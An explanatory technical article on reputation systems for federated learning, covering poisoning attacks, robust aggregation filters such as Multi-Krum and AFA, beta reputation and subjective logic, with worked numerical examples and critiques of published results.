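# Reputation systems for federated learning participants

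## Federated learning, malicious clients and the idea of a reputation score

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result, and a central server combines the results into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and proposed it for phones, whose photographs and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes the production systems that Google, Apple and Meta have since built.

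Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check directly that a client trained honestly. A client may send an update built to damage the model, or one it made without any training. One response is a reputation system, in which the server keeps a score for each client and raises or lowers it according to how the client's past updates fared. The server uses the score to decide how much the client's next update counts, or whether the client takes part at all. It remains unclear how much these scores add to a careful inspection of each round.

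### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is charging, idle and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and produces an update.
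4. The server collects the updates and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

Most of the trouble enters at step 4. The original way of combining updates is federated averaging (FedAvg), and Daly and colleagues still count it and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice. Each client counts in proportion to its data. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and the participating clients together hold $n$, the new model is

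$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the model that client $k$ sends back. Averaging the changes to the model gives the same result as averaging the models, since the weights add up to one.

Suppose clients A, B and C train a one-parameter model on 50, 30 and 20 examples, and send updates of +1.0, +1.2 and +0.9. The server averages the updates, weighted by dataset size, to get 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.04, and raises the parameter by that amount. If C is malicious and sends −14.3 instead, the average becomes −2.0, and the parameter moves nearly twice as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one. Although C has the smallest dataset, it can choose this result exactly if it knows the other two updates.

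Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can force the server's weighted sum to any value, whatever non-zero weights the server uses and however many parameters the model has. In this field, "Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. FedAvg relies on clients acting in good faith, and *BRFID* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, notes that FedAvg has no built-in way to detect or discount a hostile update.

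### How clients poison a model

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and the client then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's software and writes the update directly. Either method can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in an image.

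Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning but more expensive. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that data poisoning can only produce updates that some dataset would yield, while model poisoning can produce any vector. But model poisoning requires breaking into devices, and the paper estimates the realistic share of compromised phones at 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for data poisoning. Earlier papers on attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy commonly assumed 20 to 50%.

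At the realistic shares of compromised clients, data poisoning lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by at most two percentage points on Shejwalkar and colleagues' three benchmarks, and model poisoning lowered it by 3.7 to 10 points. They call this highly robust, which is generous when one compromised client in ten thousand can lower accuracy by ten points. Their claim is stronger when the server uses a simple defence, such as a cap on the size of each update, because accuracy then fell by less than one point in most settings even with 1% of clients compromised. Their experiments leave out backdoors, which need not lower accuracy at all.

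### Filtering each round on its own

A per-round filter replaces the plain average with a rule that accepts, rejects or limits updates using only what arrived in the current round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed one of the simplest, the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter, the server takes the middle of the clients' values. With 1.0, 1.2 and −14.3, the median is 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.04, and it would still be 1.0 if C had sent minus a million. But the median does not accept or reject C, or any other client, as a whole, because in a model with a million parameters the middle value may come from a different client each time.

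Multi-Krum accepts or rejects each client's update. It extends Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues designed for servers with $n$ clients, up to $f$ of them malicious. The server adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, so an update close to many others gets a low total. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest totals and rejects the rest.

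Krum needs $n$ to exceed $2f + 2$, so with $f = 1$ we have to extend the three-client example to five clients. Let their updates be 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and −14.3. Each update's total then covers its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.02 or 0.05 for the four honest updates and about 465 for the malicious one. With $m = 4$, the server averages the honest updates to get 1.05.

If the totals covered every other update instead of only near neighbours, some attackers could send distant values to shift the centre of the whole set, and another could send exactly that centre and be selected. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove that Multi-Krum is robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

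Two rates measure a filter's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates it rejects. Suppose an operator expects 6 attackers among 20 clients and sets Multi-Krum to keep 14 updates. If there are six attackers and the filter rejects all their updates, the rates are 100% and 0%. If two of the malicious updates look enough like honest ones to be kept, the filter rejects two honest updates instead, and the rates are 67% and 14%. In a round with no attackers, the filter still rejects six updates, all honest, for a false positive rate of 30%.

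Uneven data make these errors more common. McMahan and colleagues observed when they introduced federated learning that the data on one person's phone do not represent the population. An honest update computed from unusual data can therefore look like an attack. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested filters with 3 malicious clients among 10. Training techniques that strengthened several of the filters when images were evenly distributed across clients no longer helped reliably when the data were uneven, because the honest updates differed too much from one another.

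Bareilles and colleagues measure a filter by the squared distance between its output and the average honest update, divided by the variance of the honest updates. If $f$ of $n$ clients are attackers, no filter can push the worst-case ratio below $f/(n - 2f)$, which is one third for 20 attackers among 100 clients. An attacker can therefore do more damage under any filter when the honest clients' updates differ more.

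Filters can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a model on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in a second, and so on. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two most common of the ten classes. The harm depends heavily on the filter, though. Shejwalkar and colleagues spread a set of small photographs unevenly over 1,000 clients and report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, 86.2% for Multi-Krum, 84.2% for the median and 46.9% for Krum, which discards all but one update.

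Uneven data are especially awkward for a system that remembers past rounds, because they can cause the same error repeatedly. A client rejected by bad luck in one round will probably be accepted in the next, and its record will recover over time, but a hospital whose patients really are unusual may be rejected for the same reason every round, until its record looks like an attacker's. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) makes the exclusion of such clients one of its main criticisms of existing defences.

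### Who takes part, and how often

A record of a client's past behaviour is useful only if the client comes back. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-silo training, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that have known identities and can join every round. In cross-device training, the clients are up to ten billion phones or sensors. The server does not address these devices by identifier, and each will probably take part only once in a training task.

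Google's recent figures are only slightly better for reputation scoring. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones a round. Of 35.5 million available phones, 8.5 million contributed, about 2.3 times each on average, which is little evidence for a reputation score. For an English model, each phone could contribute at most once every 144 hours, so none could appear more than eight times in 5,000 rounds.

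The server often cannot evaluate individual clients' updates. Google's older system used secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In its newer system, phones upload encrypted training data and the training runs in protected hardware on the server side, so clients produce no updates to evaluate.

Cross-silo training suits reputation systems far better, but the threat there is weaker. Contracts bind the clients, professionals maintain their software, and Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk. Many proposals are designed for an intermediate setting, where a few dozen or a few hundred clients join an open project with long-lived accounts.

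### From verdicts to a reputation

The idea of scoring participants on their record came from online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers rate sellers, and from file-sharing networks. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, gives every member of a file-sharing network a single trust value based on other members' experience of its uploads. It weights each member's opinion by that member's own trust value. Scoring is harder in federated learning in one respect, because the server cannot inspect an update as easily as a buyer can inspect a purchase. Each update is a long list of numbers, and the server has no sure way to tell a bad update from an unusual one.

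A reputation score is a record that the server keeps for a client identity from one round to the next. Papers also use "trust score" and similar terms for a number that the server computes afresh each round, for example from how closely an update agrees with the others. Such a number is part of a per-round filter, even if it is finely graded. Shuffling the clients' names between rounds distinguishes the two, a test that follows from an observation by Karimireddy and colleagues. A method without memory produces exactly the same model after the shuffle because it does not track names over time, whereas a reputation system stops working because it depends on stable identities. A client that can rejoin under a new name therefore leaves its record behind.

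Every reputation system has three parts: the evidence it takes from a round, the rule for remembering that evidence, and the action the server takes on the resulting score. The system of Bouchiha and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, shows all of them clearly. The evidence $E$ is Multi-Krum's verdict, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, blended with a graded measure of how far the update lies from the rest. The memory is a moving average,

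$$R_{\text{new}} = \beta R_{\text{old}} + (1 - \beta) E$$

in which every client starts at 0.5 and $\beta$ has a base value of 0.95. As for action, the score affects how strongly a client's update counts when the server smooths neighbouring updates together before filtering, and a longer-term version helps decide who gets chosen for later tasks. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.95, a client whose evidence is zero in every round drops from 0.5 to about 0.25 in 14 rounds.

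Bouchiha and Blanc interpret the score as an estimate of how likely a client is to pass the filter. If the filter only accepts or rejects each update, an honest client's score settles around one minus the false positive rate, and a malicious client's around one minus the true positive rate. A mediocre filter with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% lets through four in ten malicious updates in any single round. Over many rounds, however, honest scores gather around 0.8 and malicious ones around 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the typical fluctuation is only 0.06 to 0.08, so the two groups hardly overlap.

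That calculation is the basic case for reputation. It assumes that errors in different rounds are independent and that clients behave the same way throughout. Errors are less likely to be independent when data are uneven across clients, and an attacker may behave well for fifty rounds before striking. Tracking a filter's past decisions also doesn't help if it rejects honest and malicious updates equally often.

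Reputation systems differ in the evidence they use and in how they combine it over time. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) bases reputation on the outcome of each round. When a round goes badly, every client in it loses reputation. Honest clients recover in later, successful rounds, while attackers keep appearing in bad ones. *VARS-FL* (2026) averages a client's last five quality scores, on the grounds that a single score is noisy, and gives extra credit for frequent participation. Beta reputation instead counts accepted and rejected updates.

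The server can act on reputation most directly by multiplying each client's FedAvg weight by it, as *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) does. If A and B in the three-client example have a reputation of 0.9 and C has 0.1, C's update of −14.3 leaves the average at +0.66, compared with −2.0 under plain FedAvg. But C can bring the average back to −2.0 by sending −112.7 instead. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues applies to any weight above zero, so a low reputation protects the model only if the server also filters or caps the updates, or excludes the client.

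## Beta reputation: counting accepted and rejected updates

Beta reputation estimates the probability that the filter will accept a client's next update. The server counts each client's accepted and rejected updates and uses a short formula to turn the two counts into a score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) designed the method for online marketplaces in *The Beta Reputation System*, to replace rating schemes that they considered intuitive and ad hoc.

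### Deriving the score

Call the unknown probability $p$. Before the first round the server has no evidence, so it starts by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose the filter then accepts $r$ of the client's updates and rejects $s$. If the verdicts are independent, the probability of this record for a given $p$ is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting belief by that probability and rescales the result so that the total is one. This gives a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha = r + 1$ and $\beta = s + 1$:

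$$f(p) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,\Gamma(\beta)}\; p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The gamma functions ($\Gamma$) only do the rescaling. The reputation score is the mean of the distribution:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A newcomer's score is therefore 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.8. They call this the most likely value of $p$, but it is the mean; the most likely value is 7/8, where the distribution peaks. The mean is lower because the starting belief has the same effect as one extra acceptance and one extra rejection. Laplace derived the same formula in the eighteenth century.

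An operator who wants scores to move more slowly can start from larger counts. With a starting belief of Beta(1, 1), a newcomer's score falls from 0.5 to 0.33 after its first rejection. With Beta(3, 3), it falls only to 0.43.

A verdict can be partial. Jøsang and Ismail let a half-satisfactory transaction add 0.5 to each count, and expensive transactions add more than cheap ones. A server could add 0.7 to the accepted count and 0.3 to the rejected count for an update that looks slightly odd. The score does not show how much evidence is behind it. A client with one acceptance and one rejection has the same score as a client with fifty of each, so some systems record uncertainty separately.

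### Forgetting old verdicts

A client's behaviour can change, because its data change or because an attacker takes it over. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply both counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ before adding the latest verdict:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, r_{\text{old}} + a, \qquad s_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, s_{\text{old}} + (1-a)$$

Here $a$ is 1 for an accepted update and 0 for a rejected one. The server weights all its past decisions equally when $\lambda = 1$ and counts only the latest when $\lambda = 0$. It still stores only two numbers per client.

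The table follows one client through six rounds, without forgetting and with $\lambda = 0.8$.

| Round | Verdict | $r$, $s$ ($\lambda = 1$) | Score | $r$, $s$ ($\lambda = 0.8$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | accepted | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | accepted | 2, 0 | 0.75 | 1.80, 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | accepted | 3, 0 | 0.80 | 2.44, 0 | 0.77 |
| 4 | rejected | 3, 1 | 0.67 | 1.95, 1 | 0.60 |
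| 5 | rejected | 3, 2 | 0.57 | 1.56, 1.80 | 0.48 |
| 6 | accepted | 4, 2 | 0.63 | 2.25, 1.44 | 0.57 |

In round 4, for example, the server multiplies the accepted count of 2.44 by 0.8 to get 1.95, adds 1 to the rejected count, and computes 2.95/4.95 = 0.60. Forgetting makes the recent rejections weigh more than the early acceptances. Without it, any order of four acceptances and two rejections would end at 0.63.

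Forgetting also limits how much evidence a client can accumulate. Even if every update is accepted, $r$ cannot exceed $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$. This limit is 10 in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which applies beta reputation to language models that negotiate with one another. The score is therefore limited too, and a client with a perfect record can reach at most 0.92 with $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.67 with $\lambda = 0$.

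Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the benefit of forgetting with a participant who receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score returns to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it falls from 0.91 to below 0.5 after seven bad ratings. A low forgetting factor makes the score settle faster, but at a less extreme value.

The designer must also decide what happens to a client's score when it sits out a round. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* discounts the counts after every episode, with or without new evidence, so an absent participant's score drifts back towards 0.5. That would be a poor choice for phones that rarely take part. If $\lambda = 0.95$ and a phone takes part once every 50 rounds, each accepted or rejected update would keep less than 8% of its weight by the phone's next update.

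### Adaptive Federated Averaging

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, combined beta counts with a per-round filter. Their method, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), uses the score $p_k$ of client $k$ as a weight alongside its number of training examples $n_k$. In each round the server does the following:

1. It averages the clients' models, giving client $k$ a weight proportional to $p_k n_k$.
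2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and the average. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. It computes the mean, median and standard deviation of these similarities. If the mean is below the median, it rejects every client whose similarity lies more than $\xi$ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it rejects every client that lies more than $\xi$ standard deviations above.
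4. It repeats these steps with the remaining clients until a pass rejects nobody. The threshold $\xi$ starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 after each pass, to limit the number of honest clients rejected.

The new model is the average of the set $G$ of clients that remain:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} p_k n_k w_k}{\sum_{k \in G} p_k n_k}$$

A client can be rejected for being too similar to the average because attackers who send very large values pull the average towards themselves. Their similarity is then close to 1, while that of honest clients is lower. The median similarity still belongs to an honest client if more than half of the clients are honest.

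A starting threshold of 2 is sensible because a minority of attackers would lie more than 2 standard deviations from the honest clients if all honest clients had one similarity and all attackers another. The distance would be $1/\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ standard deviations, where $f$ is the attackers' share, which gives 2.2 for three attackers among ten clients. The second pass uses a threshold of 2.5, so it can catch such a group only if the group makes up less than a fifth of the remaining clients. AFA is therefore weaker against a second kind of attacker that survives the first pass.

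After filtering, the server adds one to the accepted or rejected count of each client that took part. Muñoz-González and colleagues start from Beta(3, 3), so

$$p_k = \frac{3 + r}{6 + r + s}$$

A client with 20 acceptances and no rejections has a score of 0.88, and one with 10 acceptances and 10 rejections has a score of 0.5. If both pass the filter in the next round, each of the first client's training examples counts 1.8 times as much as each of the second's.

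Muñoz-González and colleagues describe AFA's reputation model as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step with certain probabilities. AFA doesn't model such changes, however. It uses the belief after one round as the starting belief for the next, which is the same as assuming that each client has a fixed quality and counting its accepted and rejected updates. AFA also has no forgetting factor, so a long good record takes a long time to wear off, which an attacker can exploit.

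### When AFA blocks a client

AFA uses the record both to weight clients and to permanently exclude any client for which the Beta distribution puts more than 95% probability on $p$ being below one half. The server then stops sending that client the model, which also reduces communication.

With a starting belief of Beta(3, 3), a client whose first five updates are all rejected has the distribution Beta(3, 8). The probability that $p$ is below one half equals the chance of at least three heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, which is 1 − 56/1024 = 0.945, just short of the 0.95 threshold. A sixth rejection raises it to 1 − 67/2048 = 0.967, so blocking should take at least six rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the minimum as five, and their measured average is exactly 5.0 in many settings. Counting rounds from zero or starting from Beta(2, 2) would explain the difference. One passage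 of the paper gives the threshold as 0.5, but that can't be the explanation, because a single rejection would then be enough. The one-round discrepancy has little effect on the results.

The one-half threshold matters much more, because AFA will eventually block any client whose updates the filter rejects more than half the time, even an honest hospital with unusual patients. An attacker whose updates pass 60% of the time will probably never be blocked, however much damage those updates do.

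### How well AFA worked

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested AFA on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), emails (Spambase) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They divided the data equally among 10 or 100 clients and made 30% of the clients bad. The bad clients either added large random numbers to the model, labelled all their training examples as class zero, or trained on noisy data. The table gives the percentage of test digits that each method misclassified when the bad clients changed their labels.

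| Method | 10 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 8.48 | 90.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 78.98 | 4.62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 11.55 | 7.32 |
| AFA | 2.96 | 3.98 |

AFA's error barely differs from its error without attackers, which was 2.80% with 10 clients and 3.82% with 100. Multi-Krum fails badly only with 10 clients, where its error had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the ten random divisions of the data. Across the 32 combinations of dataset, number of clients and type of client behaviour, AFA did significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and significantly worse in one. It did significantly better than the median in 20 and significantly worse in two.

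Some of these wins were over Multi-Krum, which did poorly on CIFAR-10 even without attackers. With ten honest clients, it misclassified 53% of the photographs, compared with 30% for plain averaging and 32% for AFA. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), trained the same type of network on the same photographs and found Multi-Krum slightly more accurate than AFA's filter without attackers (75.4% against 73.2%). They also found that attackers who know AFA's filtering rule can evade it and do serious damage, especially when the data are uneven, although they tested the filter without the reputation scores.

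AFA blocked every bad client on the digit, clothing and email datasets. On CIFAR-10 it blocked all the clients that sent random numbers and at least 90% of those that changed labels, but only 20% of the noisy clients in the 10-client test (6 of 30 over ten repetitions) and 2.7% in the 100-client test (8 of 300). AFA blocks clients whose models differ from the others, and the noisy clients' models were evidently too similar to be blocked. Their presence did not noticeably raise AFA's error, which stayed within half a percentage point of its error without them. Plain averaging, which kept all the noisy clients, did equally well or slightly better.

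The evidence for AFA's efficiency is convincing. AFA took 0.35 seconds to combine the models of 100 clients, compared with 4.51 for Multi-Krum and 3.68 for the median. Krum and Multi-Krum compare every pair of clients, while AFA compares each client only with the average. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculate that blocking would cut communication by 28.5% when 30% of clients send random numbers, as expected if those clients are blocked after 5 of 100 rounds.

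It is harder to tell how much the reputation scores contributed to accuracy. The experiments included no run of the filter without the scores, and the bad clients behaved the same way in every round, which a good filter can deal with without a record of their past behavior.

*Robust Aggregation for Adaptive Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Grama, Musat and colleagues, 2020) tested AFA on two small medical datasets, with privacy protection added. On a diabetes dataset spread over ten clients, AFA found the bad clients but could also block honest ones unless it was tuned carefully. It usually blocked honest clients late in training, when doing so no longer affected the model much.

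The second dataset covered 297 heart patients, divided among five clients, two of them bad. In one test the clients used differential privacy, which adds random noise to what they send to hide individual patients. AFA blocked both bad clients and one of the three honest ones. It still reached an error of about 9%, similar to the median's, while plain averaging and Multi-Krum failed to learn an accurate model. In another test the clients blurred identifying details such as age. AFA blocked the two bad clients, in rounds 5 and 21, but the model's error still grew afterwards. Grama and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small.

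### Discounted counts in OpenCLAW-Nexus

Later systems kept the beta counts but changed what they count as evidence and how they use the score. Song, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reputation-Based Federated Learning for Secure Wireless Networks*, used a beta score to choose which wireless devices take part, with a rule to keep the choice fair. *Hire When You Need to* (2023), in which a model owner recruits clients by auction, counts a verdict as positive if the client's model performs at least as well as the previous shared model, and gives recent verdicts more weight.

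*OpenCLAW-Nexus*, published in May 2026, applies discounted counts to a network with no central server, in which the participants score one another. Both counts start at 1, and after each verdict $o$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) they change as follows:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,\alpha_{\text{old}} + o, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,\beta_{\text{old}} + (1-o)$$

The score is again $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The two starting counts, which Jøsang and Ismail never discount, fade here like all the others, so a client whose updates are all accepted can approach a score of 1. The total $\alpha + \beta$ settles at 20. From then on, the rule is identical to Bouchiha and Blanc's moving average with their separate parameter $\beta$ set to 0.95.

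The two methods differ mainly for newcomers. A first rejection lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.33 in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, but only to 0.475 with the moving average. The total $\alpha + \beta$ also shows how much evidence supports a score. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* excludes clients from sensitive decisions until this total reaches 10, which takes 12 verdicts. It keeps separate scores for different kinds of task, so a client may score 0.85 for images but 0.42 for text.

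The verdicts come from tests on a public benchmark, which in the experiments was 5,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside from the training data. At least three other participants, each with a different part of the benchmark, test whether including the client's update improves accuracy, and the majority decides. This measures usefulness more directly than AFA's similarity test, but everyone must agree on a benchmark and trust it. The paper acknowledges that clients could learn to do well on the benchmark without improving the model in general.

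If honest clients receive a good verdict with probability $p_h$ and attackers with probability $p_b$, the expected gap between their scores after $T$ verdicts is

$$(p_h - p_b)\,\frac{S_T}{2\lambda^T + S_T}, \qquad S_T = 1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the fraction is 0.34 after one verdict, 0.87 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. As with the moving average, the scores end up as far apart as the two probabilities if those probabilities never change.

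If a share $\eta$ of the majority decisions is wrong, the gap between $p_h$ and $p_b$ narrows to $1 - 2\eta$ times its original size. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* assumes that a single evaluator is wrong 15% of the time and puts the majority's error rate at no more than 16.9%, because evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. This bound is cautious, since it ignores any reduction in error from voting. Under it, at least 66% of the gap would remain.

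The measured scores do not fit the formula. In a network of 1,000 machines, a fifth of them unreliable, honest machines scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40 after about 50 rounds. But the paper says the unreliable machines fail 40% of the time, which should give them scores of about 0.6, or 0.57 with the assumed evaluator errors. A caption calls the same machines Byzantine, and the lower scores would make sense if they attacked in every round.

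The scores take 50 rounds to separate, which is a long time in a training run of 100. Until then, according to the paper, the method performs about as well as FedAvg. Even after the scores separate, if attackers make up 20% of the selected clients and score 0.40 against 0.85 for honest clients, they still account for about 11% of the average.

With 20% of clients reversing the sign of their updates, *OpenCLAW-Nexus* reports 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its method, compared with 77.3% without an attack. BALANCE, a decentralised method in which clients check updates for similarity to their own, reached 71.4%. FLTrust, which weights each round's updates using a clean dataset held by a central server, reached 73.1%. These figures come from single runs, and the paper rightly does not claim that its lead over BALANCE is statistically significant. Using information from past rounds brought no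 clear gain in accuracy over methods that assess each round separately.

Choosing clients by reputation seems to have helped more. In a test where 20% of the candidates were unreliable, 91.9% of rounds succeeded, compared with 71.8% when the system chose clients at random. Choosing machines with suitable hardware, without reputation, raised the rate to 83.1%, so the remaining 8.8 points are a better estimate of what reputation added. That estimate may still be too high, because a round counted as successful only if it did not lower accuracy on the public benchmark, which also determined the reputations.

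## Subjective logic: scores that record uncertainty

A client can have a beta score of about 0.75 after two rounds or after two hundred. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in the 1990s, distinguishes these cases by splitting a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It also provides rules for combining the judgements of several parties.

### What an opinion contains

Jøsang calls such a judgement an opinion. A server's opinion on the claim "the filter will accept this client's next update" consists of four numbers:

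- belief $b$, the share of the judgement that supports the claim;
- disbelief $d$, the share that speaks against it;
- uncertainty $u$, the share that the evidence has not settled;
- base rate $a$, the probability that the server would give the claim without any evidence.

The first three add up to one. To get a single score, the server divides the unsettled share according to the base rate:

$$R = b + a\,u$$

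A newcomer has $b = d = 0$ and $u = 1$, so its score is the base rate.

If the filter has accepted $r$ of a client's updates and rejected $s$, the opinion is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains that the prior weight $W$ sets how fast uncertainty falls as evidence comes in. $W$ is usually 2, and because it is above zero, some uncertainty always remains. *PaTAS* (2025) relies on this property when it applies opinions to neural networks.

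Each opinion with nonzero uncertainty corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha = r + aW$ and $\beta = s + (1-a)W$. Its mean is $(r + aW)/(r+s+W)$, which equals $b + au$. With $W = 2$ and $a = 0.5$, this mean is the beta reputation score of the previous section. We can recover the counts from the opinion with $r = Wb/u$ and $s = Wd/u$.

The table compares three clients at these settings. The last column gives the standard deviation of the Beta distribution.

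| Accepted, rejected | $b$ | $d$ | $u$ | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.29 |
| 2, 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.19 |
| 60, 20 | 0.732 | 0.244 | 0.024 | 0.744 | 0.05 |

The second and third clients have almost the same score, but the server has far more evidence about the third. The second client's true acceptance rate has a 12.5% chance of being below one half, compared with less than one in 100,000 for the third.

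Recording uncertainty helps only if the server acts on it. A server that weights clients by $b + au$ at the usual settings trains the same model as one that uses beta reputation. The server could instead withhold sensitive work from any client whose uncertainty is above a limit. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* has nearly the same rule, since its minimum evidence total of 10 corresponds to an uncertainty of about 0.2. Alternatively, the server could lower the base rate $a$. At $a = 0$, the score is belief alone, and the second and third clients get 0.50 and 0.73.

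Because forgetting limits how much evidence a client can accumulate, the uncertainty in its score never falls below a minimum. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, that minimum is 2/22, or about 0.09.

### Combining opinions from several servers

Subjective logic extends the counts of accepted and rejected updates with rules for combining opinions. Suppose server A has accepted both updates it has received from a client, so its opinion is (0.5, 0, 0.5), written as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Server B has accepted 4 of the same client's updates and rejected 14, which gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). A mostly trusts B as a source, with the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) about it.

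A first discounts B's opinion. In the form that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief by its own belief in B, and everything else becomes uncertainty:

$$b' = b_{AB}\,b_B, \qquad d' = b_{AB}\,d_B, \qquad u' = d_{AB} + u_{AB} + b_{AB}\,u_B$$

The discounted opinion is (0.16, 0.56, 0.28). A then fuses it with its own opinion. If the two opinions are $(b_1, d_1, u_1)$ and $(b_2, d_2, u_2)$, the result is

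$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}, \qquad d = \frac{d_1u_2 + d_2u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}$$

Here the denominator is 0.64, and the fused opinion is (0.34, 0.44, 0.22). With a base rate of 0.5, the client's score at A falls from 0.75 to 0.45.

Converting the opinions back into counts makes the procedure easier to judge. Fusion adds the two sets of counts. Discounting with a trust of 0.8 reduces B's 18 verdicts to about 5, a much larger reduction than the 0.8 suggests. However long B's record were, the discounted opinion would keep an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so it could never count for more than 8 verdicts. This cap makes sense if A fears that B's whole record may be worthless, but it discards good evidence if A instead thinks that B gets a fifth of its verdicts wrong. A variant called evidence-based subjective logic applies the trust to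 the counts themselves, so a weight of 0.8 would keep 14.4 of the 18 verdicts.

Adding counts is correct only when the two servers judged different updates independently. If B had copied its verdicts from A, fusion would count the same evidence twice, and the resulting uncertainty would be too low.

### Kang's scheme for mobile networks

*Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (Kang, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first subjective-logic reputation schemes for federated learning. In this scheme, many servers recruit phones or vehicles for separate training tasks. In each round, a server rates every client good or bad, using a poisoning filter and a check that the client's computing time fits the size of its dataset. The servers publish their opinions on a shared ledger. Before a new task, a server combines its own opinion of each candidate with the other servers'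 opinions and recruits the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold.

Their opinions differ from Jøsang's in one crucial respect. Kang and colleagues set uncertainty to the probability that a data packet between client and server gets lost, and divide the rest in proportion to the verdicts:

$$b = (1-u)\,\frac{r}{r+s}, \qquad d = (1-u)\,\frac{s}{r+s}$$

Uncertainty therefore no longer depends on how much evidence the server has. With 10% packet loss, the client with two accepted updates and the client with 60 accepted and 20 rejected both have an uncertainty of 0.1. If half of that uncertainty counts toward the score, the first client scores 0.95 and the second 0.725. The first would have scored the same after one accepted update. For a newcomer, the formula divides zero by zero, and the simulation starts every client at 0.5.

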